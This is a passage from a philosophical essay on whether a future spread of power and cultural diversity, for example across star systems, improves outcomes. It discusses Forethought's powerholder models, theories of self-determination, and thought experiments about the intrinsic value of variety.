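Such deals require unusual trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul is keeping his promise, and also that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. A contract can help with the first but not the second. Ord also notes that trade can reward bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. He thinks moral trade would usually improve the world, but it is only guaranteed to do so by the traders' own standards.

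Threats are more dangerous. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat them unless a person who does care hands over resources. People with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and so may lose the most from bargaining. If suffering matters much more than happiness, carrying out even a few threats could cancel most of the good in the future.

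Trade also achieves little between bodhisattvas and rivals. Two people who worship different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with someone who cares mostly about nature. Even if two people who each own a galaxy found a use for both that satisfied them almost completely, each would get only about twice as much as she could alone.

### Goods that everyone values a little

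Larger gains are possible if many people care slightly about the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself or with something everybody values, such as civilizations of happy people. She values the simulations a thousand times as much, so on her own she will choose them. But if everyone chooses the shared good, she gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to her, which is a thousand times better by her own standards. The shared good is a moral public good, meaning that people value it for moral reasons whether or not they helped provide it.

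*The value of moral diversity* expresses each person's utility as u = x + m × y, where x is spending on the good that only she values, y is everyone's total spending on the shared good, and m is how much she values a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of her own. Suppose N people have one unit each. If they all spend it on themselves, each has a utility of 1. If they all spend it on the shared good, y equals N and each has a utility of mN. Spending on the shared good therefore leaves them at least as well off only if N ≥ 1/m. In the galaxy example m is 1/1,000, so the deal needs at least a thousand people.

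Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders makes more deals possible, up to about a million people. Forethought doubts that m could be much smaller, partly because a preference that weak may be no different from none. But its essay on moral public goods finds it "somewhat plausible" that people will value their own goods a few billion times as much as shared ones, in which case a million people would be far too few.

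Adding people can also lead them to make narrower deals. Forethought imagines ten people from ten nations who value national glory 80 per cent as much as copies of themselves, and a universal form of pleasure 11 per cent as much. All ten gain by pooling their resources for pleasure, because 10 × 0.11 is 1.1, which is more than the 1 they each get from copies. Forethought says that if there were two people from each nation, each pair would prefer to pool their resources for national glory. This is wrong by its own formula, because glory would be worth 2 × 0.8, or 1.6, and pleasure 20 × 0.11, or 2.2. But if the twenty came from two nations of ten, glory would be worth 10 × 0.8, or 8, and they would have good reason to abandon the universal deal.

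Even when a deal benefits everyone, each person would rather keep her own galaxy while the others give up theirs. In the galaxy example, she would then get 1,000.999 units of utility instead of 1,000. Forethought models a contract that takes effect only if 90 per cent of people sign it. Hardly anyone expects her own signature to decide the result, so in a population of 100 million the contract has a 0.001 per cent chance of taking effect, even when each signatory would pay $1 for a benefit of $900. Forethought therefore prefers taxation by one government or a few, and warns against millions of independent polities that cannot make one another contribute.

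### Equals who disagree

The two models above treat people's values as developing separately, but powerholders could also improve one another's values by arguing. A dictator might hear only from flatterers who depend on him, while someone who shares power has equals who can tell her she is wrong. Forethought thinks most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to each other rather than only to their own admirers.

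A larger group of powerholders is more likely to include a champion for a rare but important insight. For example, almost everyone might think that only conscious experience matters, when there is another kind of good they would value if somebody explained it well. People without power could explain it too, but they might lack the means to develop their case or be afraid to press it. Forethought expects this benefit to run out at about 10,000 powerholders. A group that size should include someone willing to have AI systems make the best case for every known value system and invent millions of new ones, so it would no longer need a sincere believer in each.

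### Destroyers

Having more powerholders also raises the chance that one of them would ruin the future for everyone. One might try to set off a physical process that destroys the universe, or threaten to do so to extort concessions from the others. Another might start a wasteful race by trying to spread through space as fast as possible.

If a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero and the rate of destroyers is d, the expected value becomes

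p/(p + q) × [(1 − d)ᴺ − (1 − p − q − d)ᴺ]

The table again assumes that bodhisattvas and rivals each make up 1 in 10,000 people. The last column adds an invented destroyer rate of 1 in 100,000.

| Powerholders | Expected value, no destroyers | Expected value, with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 43.2% | 39.1% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 18.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 0.002% |

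When few people hold power, adding another can hardly make things worse, because the future is probably worth close to nothing without a bodhisattva among them. Once the group probably includes a bodhisattva, another person adds little benefit but might be a destroyer. Forethought's "wild guess" is that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers, and it finds that expected value peaks at about 10,000 powerholders.

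This limit matters only if one person could destroy so much. Forethought thinks that rather unlikely, because the others could, for example, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a commitment they can verify. If the chance that one person could do it is 10 per cent, the expected values in the table become about 43 per cent for 10,000 powerholders, 47 per cent for 100,000 and 45 per cent for a million. The range of 10,000 to a million is therefore a judgement about how seriously to take each model.

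### How far the estimate can be trusted

Forethought warns that its conclusion is very sensitive to guesses about rates that are hard to estimate. The rate of rivals matters especially. If rivals make up 1 in 100 people and bodhisattvas 1 in 10,000, the expected value levels off at about 1 per cent after a few hundred powerholders. Forethought's earlier *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that if 1 in 10,000 people are altruists of the right kind, they will be only about 1 in 1,000 of the people whose appetite for resources never diminishes. Most of the others would be rivals, so the expected value would level off at around 0.1 per cent within a few dozen powerholders. Any large benefit from spreading power further would then have to come from shared goods or better reflection.

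The case for shared goods depends in turn on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes however much good each dollar does, and a deal that made shared goods cheaper wouldn't change how much they gave. Spreading power can even reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose each person values the first unit of resources they keep at 1, gets nothing from keeping more, and values each unit spent on a shared good at 0.01. A dictator with 100 units keeps one and spends 99 on the shared good. If fifty people have two units each, they each keep one and spend only 50 in total on the shared good. They wouldn't agree to all give up their first units, because each person would lose 1 and gain only 50 × 0.01, or 0.5.

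Forethought also assumes that the correct morality is linear, so twice the resources produce twice the value. By "correct" it means the morality that the article's author would endorse on reflection. A rival could use the same model but call her own morality "correct", and she would also find that sharing power with more people improved her chances.

If value has diminishing returns, Forethought thinks the case for diversity probably becomes stronger. Scoring results by their square roots, which favoured keeping all ten value systems in the earlier example, also favours having more powerholders here. When bodhisattvas and rivals are equally common, one powerholder gives an average score of 0.5, two give about 0.60, and a very large number give about 0.71. Adding powerholders therefore raises the average score even after the average share has stopped rising.

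Powerholders would also probably differ less than people picked at random. If 10,000 of them belong to ten groups whose members all think alike, the model should count them as ten people, and the expected value falls from 43 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Forethought thinks this matters most when a few people seize power together, since they will probably be a close-knit group with similar backgrounds. People of bad character may also be more likely to seize power, and extreme concentration of power is unfair whatever its results. For these reasons, and because value may have diminishing returns, Forethought's best guess is that the ideal amount of moral diversity is greater than its models suggest.

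### Many powerholders, one order

In these models, disagreement among powerholders has only instrumental value, even though the bodhisattvas want a universe of varied beings. If one person were certain to hold the correct values and act on them, there would be no reason under the auction model to share power with anyone else.

Expected value in the models also depends on how many people hold power, not on how many civilizations there are. Ten civilizations that each obey one ruler have ten powerholders, so by the formula for bodhisattvas and rivals they can expect to achieve about 0.1 per cent of possible value. A single republic in which 10,000 independent-minded citizens each control a share of the resources can expect 43 per cent, and it can also tax them to pay for shared goods. If its citizens grew too alike, as Mill feared the English would, separate ways of life could help to bring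 up people who differ, but this would not require separate governments.

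## Respect for self-determination instead of diversity as a goal

Defenders of self-determination argue that outsiders must respect a people's claim to run its own affairs. Their argument rests on what outsiders owe that people, whereas most of the writers discussed so far consider what its differences add to the future, such as beauty, safety or better ideas. Peoples who are free to choose will usually choose differently from one another, so variety tends to follow, but on this view nobody has a duty to produce it.

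### A goal to promote and a claim to respect

Someone with a goal has a reason to do whatever advances it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this promoting a value and contrasts it with honouring one. A person who honours peace refuses to fight, while a person who promotes it might fight one war to prevent two others.

Suppose that three small peoples will drop their customs if a fourth opens its ports to trade. If diversity is the goal, there is a reason to blockade the ports, because coercing one people would save three ways of life. But if peoples have a claim to run their own affairs, the decision to open the ports belongs to the fourth people, however many customs are at stake elsewhere. Treating self-determination as a goal to promote could also give someone a reason to conquer one people, if that would save three others from conquest. Each people's claim to respect counts against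 this, because it limits what anyone may do to that people.

Someone can think a varied world is better and still refuse to coerce anyone to bring it about, just as she can hope her brother will marry while knowing that the decision is his.

### Why membership matters

In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) ask which groups might have a right to a state of their own. They argue that the supporters of Tottenham Football Club have no such right, but that "encompassing groups" might. The cultures of these groups extend to many parts of life, including work, family, food and holidays, and people who grow up in them learn from them what they might do with their lives. Members belong because others recognize them as members, not because they have achieved anything, and membership is an important part of how they see themselves. Members have fewer good options if the group decays,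 and their self-respect suffers if others despise it.

Self-government can protect a group from persecution or neglect. Margalit and Raz consider the argument that it is also good in itself because people need to express their group membership in politics. They reply that people can do this in a state they share with other groups. They also hold that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals. A group's claim to self-government therefore depends partly on how many members it has, but not on how unusual it is.

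The right they defend gives the decision to the group, whose choice can bind others even when it is mistaken. The group has this right only if it is a substantial majority in its territory and an overwhelming majority wants independence. Its motive must be to protect its prosperity and self-respect, which rules out seceding to keep control of uranium mines. It must also be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights and must limit serious damage to other countries. But if the Scots meet these conditions, they need not stay in Great Britain just because the English like belonging to a larger country. By the same reasoning, a people need not keep its customs just because its neighbours would like to live in a more varied galaxy.

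In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka based his defense of minority rights on individual freedom. He argued that people need options in order to choose how to live, and that they learn from their culture what the options are and why anyone might care about them. He therefore called culture a "context of choice". People can move from one culture to another, but he compared this to taking a vow of poverty, which some people choose but nobody should be required to do. He thought the value of diversity was a weak argument for minority rights on its own, because the majority's benefit from diversity would be spread thinly, while particular people might bear heavy burdens.

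### Respecting peoples who live differently

These arguments explain why a people needs a culture, but not why outsiders should respect one they think inferior. In *Nation and Universe*, Walzer (1989) contrasts two ways of believing that morality applies to everyone. "Covering-law universalism" holds that there is one law and one correct understanding of the good life for all. "Reiterative universalism" holds that each people works these out for itself and should recognize that others do the same. He finds the second in the Book of Amos, where God reminds the Israelites that he also brought the Philistines from Caphtor and the Syrians from Kir, so that each people had its own liberation and did not have to copy Israel's.

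Walzer imagines a hundred architects from different times and places, each designing a home, a temple or a school. They could all succeed with very different buildings, because they live in different conditions and have different ideas of what living, praying and studying involve. This variety would arise without anyone setting out to produce a hundred styles. Walzer says we value the results of self-determination "only insofar as they are self-determined".

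This separates Walzer from those who value variety as part of a larger whole. The nineteenth-century Italian nationalist Giuseppe Mazzini pictured the nations as an orchestra, each playing its own instrument. Walzer objects that they are giving separate performances, not playing one symphony, and may well sound terrible together. He praises Mazzini for accepting that other nations may play what they please, and would praise him more if he also listened to them.

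In *The Law of Peoples*, John Rawls (1999) defends respect for some societies he considers less than fully just. He calls a society "decent" if it has no aggressive aims, secures basic human rights, consults its members, and has laws that its officials sincerely believe serve a common idea of justice. His invented example is Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office but people of other religions can worship without fear. Officials there must answer objections from every group, and protest has led to important reforms in the position of women.

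Rawls thinks liberal democracy is superior to Kazanistan's system. He also believes that some ways of life are good in themselves, but sets that belief aside. He relies only on the claims that people benefit from attachment to their own culture and from taking part in its public life, and that contempt from outsiders causes bitterness. He adds that peoples choosing rules for their relations with each other would reject any principle that let gains to others outweigh one people's losses. They would presumably also reject a duty to make sacrifices for the sake of diversity among peoples.

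Catherine Audard describes two opposite criticisms of Rawls's theory. Some critics think it tolerates too many limits on individual rights, while others, including John Gray, think it spreads liberal standards under another name. Rawls answers the first criticism by distinguishing how peoples treat each other from how they treat their own members. For example, a government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, even though only the Catholic Church has a hierarchy. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can change churches without moving, while leaving a people usually means emigrating.

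International law already contains claims of this kind. The United Nations General Assembly adopted its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Article 3 gives these peoples a right to self-determination, including the freedom to pursue their own cultural development, and Article 8 protects them from forced assimilation. The preamble affirms that all peoples contribute to the diversity and richness of civilizations, but a people does not have to prove its contribution, or have customs unlike those of other peoples, to hold these rights.

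Self-determination need not mean a separate state. Article 4 of the Declaration provides for self-government in internal and local affairs, and under Article 46 the Declaration does not support any attempt to break up existing states. In *National Self-Determination: A Sub- and Inter-State Conception*, Chaim Gans proposes something similar for every national group. Each would have special privileges in its homeland, but normally within a larger state. Margalit and Raz do defend a right to independence, but they think an impartial tribunal would judge such claims far better than the group itself. They leave the decision to the group only because no tribunal can enforce its rulings. Federated could therefore satisfy the claims of its ten peoples if it had courts that even the central authority obeyed.

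### Three cases in which the views part

Suppose the ten peoples of Federated trade, travel and intermarry for centuries until they all share one way of life. Nobody has pressured them, and welfare has risen from 9.8 to 10 in every system. Someone who values diversity for its own sake has to count the loss of nine ways of life. At the earlier figure of 27 units for all nine, the loss is greater than the gain in welfare, so on this view the world is worse than before. A defender of self-determination has no objection. Rawls even hoped for some convergence, since he thought decent societies that were treated with respect might come to see the advantages of liberal institutions for themselves.

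Walzer would doubt that the ten peoples had been free. He thinks people can borrow from one another, as writers borrow plots, but cannot make themselves the same without repressing their creative powers. This is a plausible prediction about what free peoples will do. If it proved false, his principle would not justify keeping the ten apart. But his suspicion is worth acting on, because neighbours can make customs hard to keep without forbidding them, as Levy's example of the assimilation machine suggests.

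In a second case, a people lives by herding and speaks a language unlike any other. Most of its members want to learn a common language and move to the towns, but the central authority forbids this because theirs is the last herding society. Someone who wants diversity has a reason to support the ban, though she may think the herders' unhappiness outweighs that reason. A defender of self-determination would condemn the ban even if the herders were happy. Heyd reports Raz's view that there is no reason to preserve ossified cultures that can no longer serve their members. Heyd himself finds it hard to justify saving a culture whose members have lost interest in its future.

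A believer in diversity could reply that herding under guard is a different way of life from herding by choice, so the ban would destroy what it is meant to preserve. This is true of customs that depend on sincere belief, such as prayer. But a language can survive for generations among people who would rather speak another, and in that case she needs some value besides diversity to condemn the ban.

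The herders' own elders might impose the ban instead. If a people's claim to self-determination rests on what membership does for individuals, the elders cannot use it to defend a rule that most members reject. Kymlicka distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at a particular time. In the 1960s, French-speaking Quebec rapidly abandoned much of its Catholic way of life but remained a distinct society. Walzer describes nationalists who invent a single ancient tradition and suppress whatever doesn't fit, even though a nation's customs have always been open to revision.

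In a third case, a planner surveys the 100 star systems, notices that nobody lives as a nomad, and proposes to create a nomadic culture in an empty system. Someone who values diversity has a reason to help, but respect for self-determination gives no such reason, because there are no nomads yet to make a claim. It also gives no reason to stop adults who volunteer, since they would be choosing their own way of life even if the planner only wanted them to fill a gap.

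It would be different if the planner raised children to be nomads and hid every alternative from them. The children would have a complaint as individuals, even before they became a people. If their descendants later embraced the nomadic life as their own, outsiders would have to respect it like any other way of life, however artificial its origin. Outsiders would also have to let the descendants settle down, even though that would leave the planner's collection without nomads again.

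### Whether people need a culture of their own

In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron questioned how much people need to belong to a particular culture. He described someone who lives in San Francisco, has Irish ancestors, learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, listens to Italian opera and practises Buddhist meditation. Such a person takes her options from many cultures without belonging fully to any of them. Waldron concluded that people need cultural materials to make choices, but that these need not come from one intact culture. If he is right, nobody strictly needs to be a member of a particular people, though many enjoy it.

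Kymlicka replied that this person still lives within her own culture, the English-speaking society of the United States, and is enjoying the variety it has absorbed from many others. She has a common language, schools, and an economy she understands. A herder whose language the authorities had banned would lack these, and opera and Chinese food would not replace them.

The reply is convincing about people who lose their society suddenly, but less so about the distant future, because Unified could also provide a language, schools and a wide choice of ways to live. Children who grew up there would have the context of choice that Kymlicka thinks freedom requires. His argument therefore supports protecting existing peoples from absorption, but it doesn't show that there should be more than one people.

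Kwame Anthony Appiah, another philosopher, objects to preserving cultures for their own sake. He argues in *The Ethics of Identity* (2005) that cultures matter because of the people who live in them. Heyd reports that Appiah welcomes some variety within a culture but thinks variety between cultures can be good only from the point of view of a "liberal spectator". Heyd partly disagrees, because cultures can stimulate each other.

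The hardest cases for Appiah involve parents who want a culture to outlive them. In the collection *Multiculturalism*, Charles Taylor defended Quebec policies meant to ensure that future generations would include French speakers. Appiah replied in the same collection that the state goes too far if it requires French-speaking parents to educate their children in French. He thought respect for autonomy should limit one generation's power to make the next resemble it.

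Taylor's supporters can point out that English schools also shape children, and that no policy lets a child choose her own language. This is a good reply to anyone who objects to all cultural influence, but Appiah can accept it and still distinguish between offering French schools and closing the others. If most families stopped using the French schools, he would regret it only if someone were worse off.

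### Dissenters and the right to leave

Members of a people rarely agree about how to live. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas concluded from this that groups have no rights of their own and that their authority depends on members' willingness to stay. Outsiders should therefore leave communities alone, including illiberal ones, as long as members are free to leave. He later accepted that this would allow some communities to keep children out of school or deny them conventional medicine, but he feared these communities less than a state strong enough to impose one standard on everyone.

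Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, objected that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A girl who marries at fifteen with little schooling may have no money and no idea how people live elsewhere. As Galston argued, permission to leave is not enough without the knowledge and skills to use it. Kukathas could answer that guaranteeing these would require giving the state authority over every child's upbringing. That is a serious objection to letting the state prescribe everything children learn, but not to requiring that they learn to read.

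Kukathas also thought that people can leave only if a wider society will take them in. Rawls says that decent societies should help people emigrate, especially because religious freedom there may be unequal. He acknowledges that the right to leave might seem pointless if no other country has to accept the emigrants, and replies that the right to marry also depends on finding someone willing. But a person who finds nobody to marry isn't trapped in a marriage, whereas someone whom no country accepts remains under the rulers she wanted to escape.

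In civilizations too remote for anyone to leave, dissenters would have to rely on rights at home, such as Rawls's requirement that officials answer objections, or break away and form a new community nearby. Walzer considers the response to such a breakaway group the critical test of any nationalism, because a nation that has won its freedom often denies it to the next group that asks. Accepting the new community may add to the galaxy's variety, but a people has the same reason to accept dissenters who differ from it only over who should govern them.

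### What founders owe their descendants

Settlers in an empty star system choose the laws, schools and religion their children will grow up with. They may choose badly, but they violate no people's right to self-determination, because no people lives there yet. Margalit and Raz say the right belongs to a territory's inhabitants, so occupying an uninhabited island cannot violate it. They limit their argument to a world that is already inhabited, like ours, and allow that other principles might apply if there were vast, fertile, unoccupied lands.

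If a group of monks wants to found a monastery world, others should let them, because they have a claim to shape their own lives. But the monks cannot consent on behalf of people born there two hundred years later. It is also hard to see how the monks could wrong those people. If traders had settled the system instead, different couples would have met and had different children. A descendant of the monks whose life is worth living cannot say she would have been better off with the traders, because she would never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

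Heyd uses the problem to reject a child's supposed right to an open future, which some people invoke against cloning. A clone could not have been born as anyone else, so cloning did not take other possibilities away from her. He thinks the same is true of upbringing that forms a child's deepest characteristics. This seems to go too far, because a girl on the monastery world who learns only the language of the liturgy would still have been the same girl if her teachers had added a second language. She already exists when they decide what to teach her, and their decision can make her life worse.

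The founders' choice of who settles a world is therefore different from the rules they leave for treating its future inhabitants. Someone who buries a mine that explodes two centuries later wrongs the people it injures, even though none of them was alive when he buried it. A charter that makes it a crime to leave, or forbids schools to mention other worlds, can harm people born later in a similar way.

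The founders cannot leave every possibility open, since no child can grow up in ten religions and a hundred languages. They don't need to, because, as Walzer notes, people can inherit a life and still possess it as their own. The monks may teach their children to pray, but they should also teach them that others live differently, let them argue with their elders, and allow them to change the rules as adults.

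In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested a stricter limit in a letter to James Madison. He thought no generation could bind the next, and calculated that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations also inherit benefits, and that regularly expiring laws would cause disorder. A charter that descendants can amend by a reasonable majority avoids most of that disorder while leaving them free to abandon the founders' values.

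These safeguards would achieve little if the founders could design their descendants' minds. Suppose they create people who will always love the monastic life and never want to question it. These people could hold free elections, read about every other world, and still change nothing. Nobody would be coercing them, and if the founders had designed different minds, different people would have existed instead. A critic could deny that such people govern themselves in any sense worth respecting, but she would have to explain how their contentment differs from an ordinary attachment to the way one grew up. Otherwise she has to say that they make the future worse even though nobody has wronged them, which is a judgement about outcomes rather than anyone's claims.

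Ordinary founders may also have to make such judgements. If a founder could settle either ten monastery worlds or ten worlds that differ, and the inhabitants would be equally free and well off either way, respect for self-determination doesn't favour either plan. If she thinks variety makes the future better, she can choose the differing worlds without overriding anybody's wishes. But once peoples have lived on those worlds for centuries, she could no longer stop them from becoming alike without violating their claim to decide for themselves.

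## Whether the preference for variety survives when its benefits are removed

A founder might prefer to settle ten different worlds rather than ten monastery worlds, even though their people would be equally free and well off. She may value variety itself. She may also be picturing the monastery worlds as duller places to live, even after being told that their people would be just as well off. Defenders of variety say that they still prefer it when it brings no benefits. Critics answer that people cannot fully exclude the benefits when they imagine such cases.

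### A capsule, a box and a genie

In the first of three thought experiments, Baum and Owe imagine filling a capsule that will outlast the universe. Although nobody will ever open it, they would put in a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three of the same object, and they think a second cup would add less value than the first. But the objects would be the last relics of human civilization, so their value might depend on their history, as the value of Napoleon's hat does. Baum and Owe therefore replace them with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", invented objects that have never existed before and that people know only to be different from each other. They would still take one of each, and would still hope for one of each if the selection were random. They confidently conclude that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases.

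They reach the same conclusion about living things, assuming that no occupant's quality of life depends on who else is in the capsule. They would rather save three different organisms than three similar ones, and three people with different moral views than three who agree, though they suspect that moral differences would matter little in the capsule. They hesitate only about pain. They tentatively prefer uniform pain, but distrust that preference because people rarely think about the diversity of bad things.

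The invented objects remove the link to history, but they add uncertainty. Suppose each kind has an even chance of being worth having. The expected number of worthwhile objects is 1.5 whether someone takes three blarghs or one of each kind, but the chance that all three are worthless is one in two with the blarghs and only one in eight with the mix. A cautious person would take one of each even if she gave variety no value. To rule out caution as the explanation, we would have to tell her that the three kinds are equally good.

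To consider larger amounts of diversity, Baum and Owe imagine a box that makes any group placed in it, such as the human population or the whole Milky Way, as diverse as possible. The box takes no effort to use and changes nothing else about its contents, including how useful their diversity is. Baum and Owe feel some attraction to a moderate amount of diversity, as with a painting that is neither plain nor messy, but on balance they think more is better. They suspect that the wish for moderation comes partly from taste and partly from the difficulty of picturing very complex systems. They also point out that too much variety does harm in real life, so people expect it to be bad even when they know it is harmless in this case.

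A critic can use the last of these explanations against the preference for variety itself. Too little variety also does harm in real life, so people may expect sameness to be bad even when they know it is harmless. Baum and Owe can answer that three objects in a sealed capsule have no use that anyone could mistake for intrinsic value. But a habit of preferring variety, like a habit of preferring moderation, could influence people even where the original reasons for it no longer apply.

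The box also raises the question of which kind of diversity to maximize. Given 100 items, Baum and Owe would choose roughly 80 to 90 types, not 100, so that some types would be more common than others and the whole would have a more complex pattern. For 100 star systems, that would mean repeating a few ways of life. Only someone who surveyed all the systems together would notice the pattern, so this preference is hard to distinguish from an observer's taste for complex patterns.

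The third thought experiment, in which a genie rearranges the universe, no longer holds other values fixed, because the arrangement with the most wellbeing might be one pattern repeated everywhere. One author would use diversity only to break ties, and so would choose Unified over Federated. The other gives diversity a small weight, and would have to decide whether it justifies giving up 2 per cent of total welfare.

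Baum and Owe are more certain that many kinds of diversity have some intrinsic value than they are of their conclusions about pain, patterns and the low weight of diversity. They expect other people to share the intuition that diversity has intrinsic value, but their evidence for it is their own opinion.

### Copied colonies and a distant planet

Livermore sets variety against a larger population in a case he calls Copied Colonies. A society sends vessels full of frozen embryos to other stars, where robots raise the first generation and each vessel becomes a permanent home for about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, every vessel carries genetically identical embryos. These are easier to produce, so the society can build many more vessels. Under the Unique Plan, it builds fewer, each with different founders. Nobody can live on the planets, so different surroundings will not make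 the colonies grow apart.

Livermore then removes the ordinary reasons for preferring the Unique Plan. Different populations might survive different dangers, so he assumes that the Identical Plan's extra colonies more than make up for the lost protection. Colonists might think less of their own projects if they knew that thousands of near copies were pursuing the same ones, so he assumes that they don't mind. Someone could object that they ought to mind, so he measures welfare by pleasure or by people's actual preferences, not by the preferences they would ideally have. Total welfare is then higher under the Identical Plan, and it is distributed among people in the same way under both. He still thinks the greater variety of experience gives us some reason to choose the Unique Plan.

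This is a harder test than the capsule, because choosing variety means giving up welfare. But a reader who sees nothing good in creating additional happy people loses nothing she cares about by choosing the Unique Plan. She might also dislike the mass production of human beings more than the sameness that results. If she would be less troubled by colonies that had become identical by chance, part of her objection must be to the copying.

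In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel asks what we would hope to find on a planet on the far side of the galaxy, which we will never see or affect. He expects readers to prefer life to bare rock, a world of reefs and forests to one of microbes, and a planet with thinking beings to one without them. He then asks whether those beings should all share the same values and ideas, and expects readers to hope they disagree. He denies wanting this in order to increase happiness or to please an imaginary spectator.

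The planet is out of reach, so its variety cannot benefit us, but it can still benefit the inhabitants. Schwitzgebel doesn't say they would be equally happy in a uniform society, and a reader could easily assume they would find one tedious. He quotes the philosopher Alexander Nehamas, who thinks that a world where everyone liked the same things would be "devoid of pleasure and interest". A welfarist would also consider such a world bad. In the first three comparisons, the better planet has more life or more thought as well as more variety. Only the last comparison is about variety of opinion, and readers come to it after agreeing three times that the richer planet is better.

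Veit's objection is more general. According to his readers, he accuses Schwitzgebel of begging the question and appeals to Hume's idea that the mind spreads itself over the things it perceives. On this view, people feel drawn to the varied planet and mistake the attraction for a property of the planet. If that is right, it counts just as much against the claim that happiness or knowledge is good independently of anyone who values it. The objection gives no special reason to doubt the value of variety, and someone who accepted it could still prefer the varied planet. To undermine that preference, a critic would have to show that it depends on a mistake about what the planet is like.

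### Lost moments, long lives and first achievements

In Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, MacAskill discusses two ways people could mistake the benefits of variety for value in itself. They may prefer variety because it usually helps them explore and learn. They may also be unsure what is valuable and want a varied future as a hedge, since some of it would then probably be worth having. He agrees that variety is often useful and that hedging is sometimes wise, but a world of copies still seems worse to him after he accounts for this. A critic can reply that people can't tell by introspection whether they have fully accounted for it. But MacAskill also gives several arguments beyond the intuition, including that a theory that values variety can avoid other problems in population ethics.

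The first case begins with a moment of love, insight or spiritual communion so wonderful that people would give up years of ordinary happiness to experience it. A second moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to produce. The world therefore consists of the second moment, repeated almost without end, and nobody ever experiences the first moment. MacAskill feels this as a tremendous loss.

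The case is persuasive because so little is given up. If the better moment is worth 100 units and the other 99, replacing one repetition among millions gives up only one unit. But the sense of loss disappears once the other moment has happened once, so it gives no reason to want a second. For civilizations, the same reasoning supports including each good way of life somewhere. A future with 91 star systems of one kind and one each of nine others would satisfy it, though it is much less diverse than a future with ten systems of each kind.

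MacAskill's second argument is about variety within one life. If you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you would probably choose many wonderful experiences over endless repetitions of the best one, even if you would never be bored. He infers that variety across lives is probably good too. He connects the two through an idea from the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare that an impartial person should judge an outcome as if she were going to live through every life in it. He thinks this comparison should carry some weight, without insisting that the right trade-offs are the same within a life and across lives.

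Critics can question both steps. Pleasures ordinarily fade with repetition, so a reader may still imagine tedium even after accepting that the repeated experience never becomes boring. She would then be counting boredom twice, because the welfare figures already account for any boredom. A person also usually remembers earlier experiences, and later ones can build on them, as when someone returns to a city she loved when she was young. If she forgot each experience before the next began, she might see less reason to avoid repeating the best one.

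Even if the preference for variety survived the loss of memory, it might show only that a varied life is better for the person who lives it. Livermore cites Ben Bramble's view that repeating a pleasure adds nothing to a person's lifetime wellbeing. If Bramble is right, variety is part of each person's welfare. A world of identical people could then give each of them a richly varied life, and nobody would experience the repetition between lives. We would have to imagine an observer living all the lives in turn to find a further loss. A utilitarian who thinks the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance may be willing to do that, but others can object that it treats separate people as one.

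MacAskill's third argument starts from art and achievements. Michelangelo's *David* seems more valuable than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. He thinks that if later examples add less value, the same could be true of lives and experiences. Someone who values only welfare could also say that the original *David* mattered because it made a new kind of experience possible.

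But replicas usually differ from originals in more than when they were made. The first polar explorers had no proven route to follow, as later ones did, and the original sculptor had to invent the statue that the maker of a replica only copies. To separate novelty from achievement, imagine two sculptors in distant galaxies who independently carve identical statues, one a year before the other. The second sculptor solved the same problems without help, and it is hard to believe that her work is worth less because of a statue she could never have known about. Anyone who agrees values achievement more than novelty, and should not assume that the existence of an unknown civilization like ours would make ours worth less.

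### What students said about moral diversity

These thought experiments mostly record what philosophers think. Haidt, Rosenberg and Hom (2003), in *Differentiating diversities*, asked students at the University of Virginia how much diversity they wanted around them. The first study covered 32 members of a fraternity, and the second covered 39 psychology students who belonged to no fraternity or sorority. The students rated each kind of diversity for the university as a whole, a seminar of ten people and a roommate, on a scale from 0 (everyone would be like them) to 9 (most people would be unlike them and spread across all the categories).

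The table averages their ratings for three demographic differences (social class, ethnicity and religion) and four moral or political ones (views on abortion, gun control, the environment and affirmative action).

| Setting | Fraternity, demographic | Fraternity, moral | Psychology students, demographic | Psychology students, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 6.2 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| Seminar | 7.1 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
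| Roommate | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Both groups wanted less moral than demographic diversity in every setting. Students wanted the most diversity in the seminar, although Haidt and colleagues had expected them to want the most at the university, where they would have the least contact with it. This fits the view that people want variety where they can learn from it, and suggests that in ordinary life much of the preference for variety depends on its benefits.

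In the third study, Haidt and colleagues gave 248 students 15 facts about a stranger, one at a time, such as that the person was Muslim or strongly opposed gay rights. Some students imagined the stranger as a coursework partner and others as a date. For every fact, the most common response was that it would make no difference. On average, demographic differences hardly affected students' willingness to work with someone, while moral differences reduced it. Both kinds of difference made students more reluctant to go on a date, except that they were glad to date someone from a wealthy family.

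All three studies relied on what students at one university said about imaginary situations. The students were also thinking about people they would have to live or work with, so the results do not show what they would want for a planet they could never visit. Haidt and colleagues say they have not shown that moral diversity is bad, since contact with people who disagree might be good for students who would rather avoid it.

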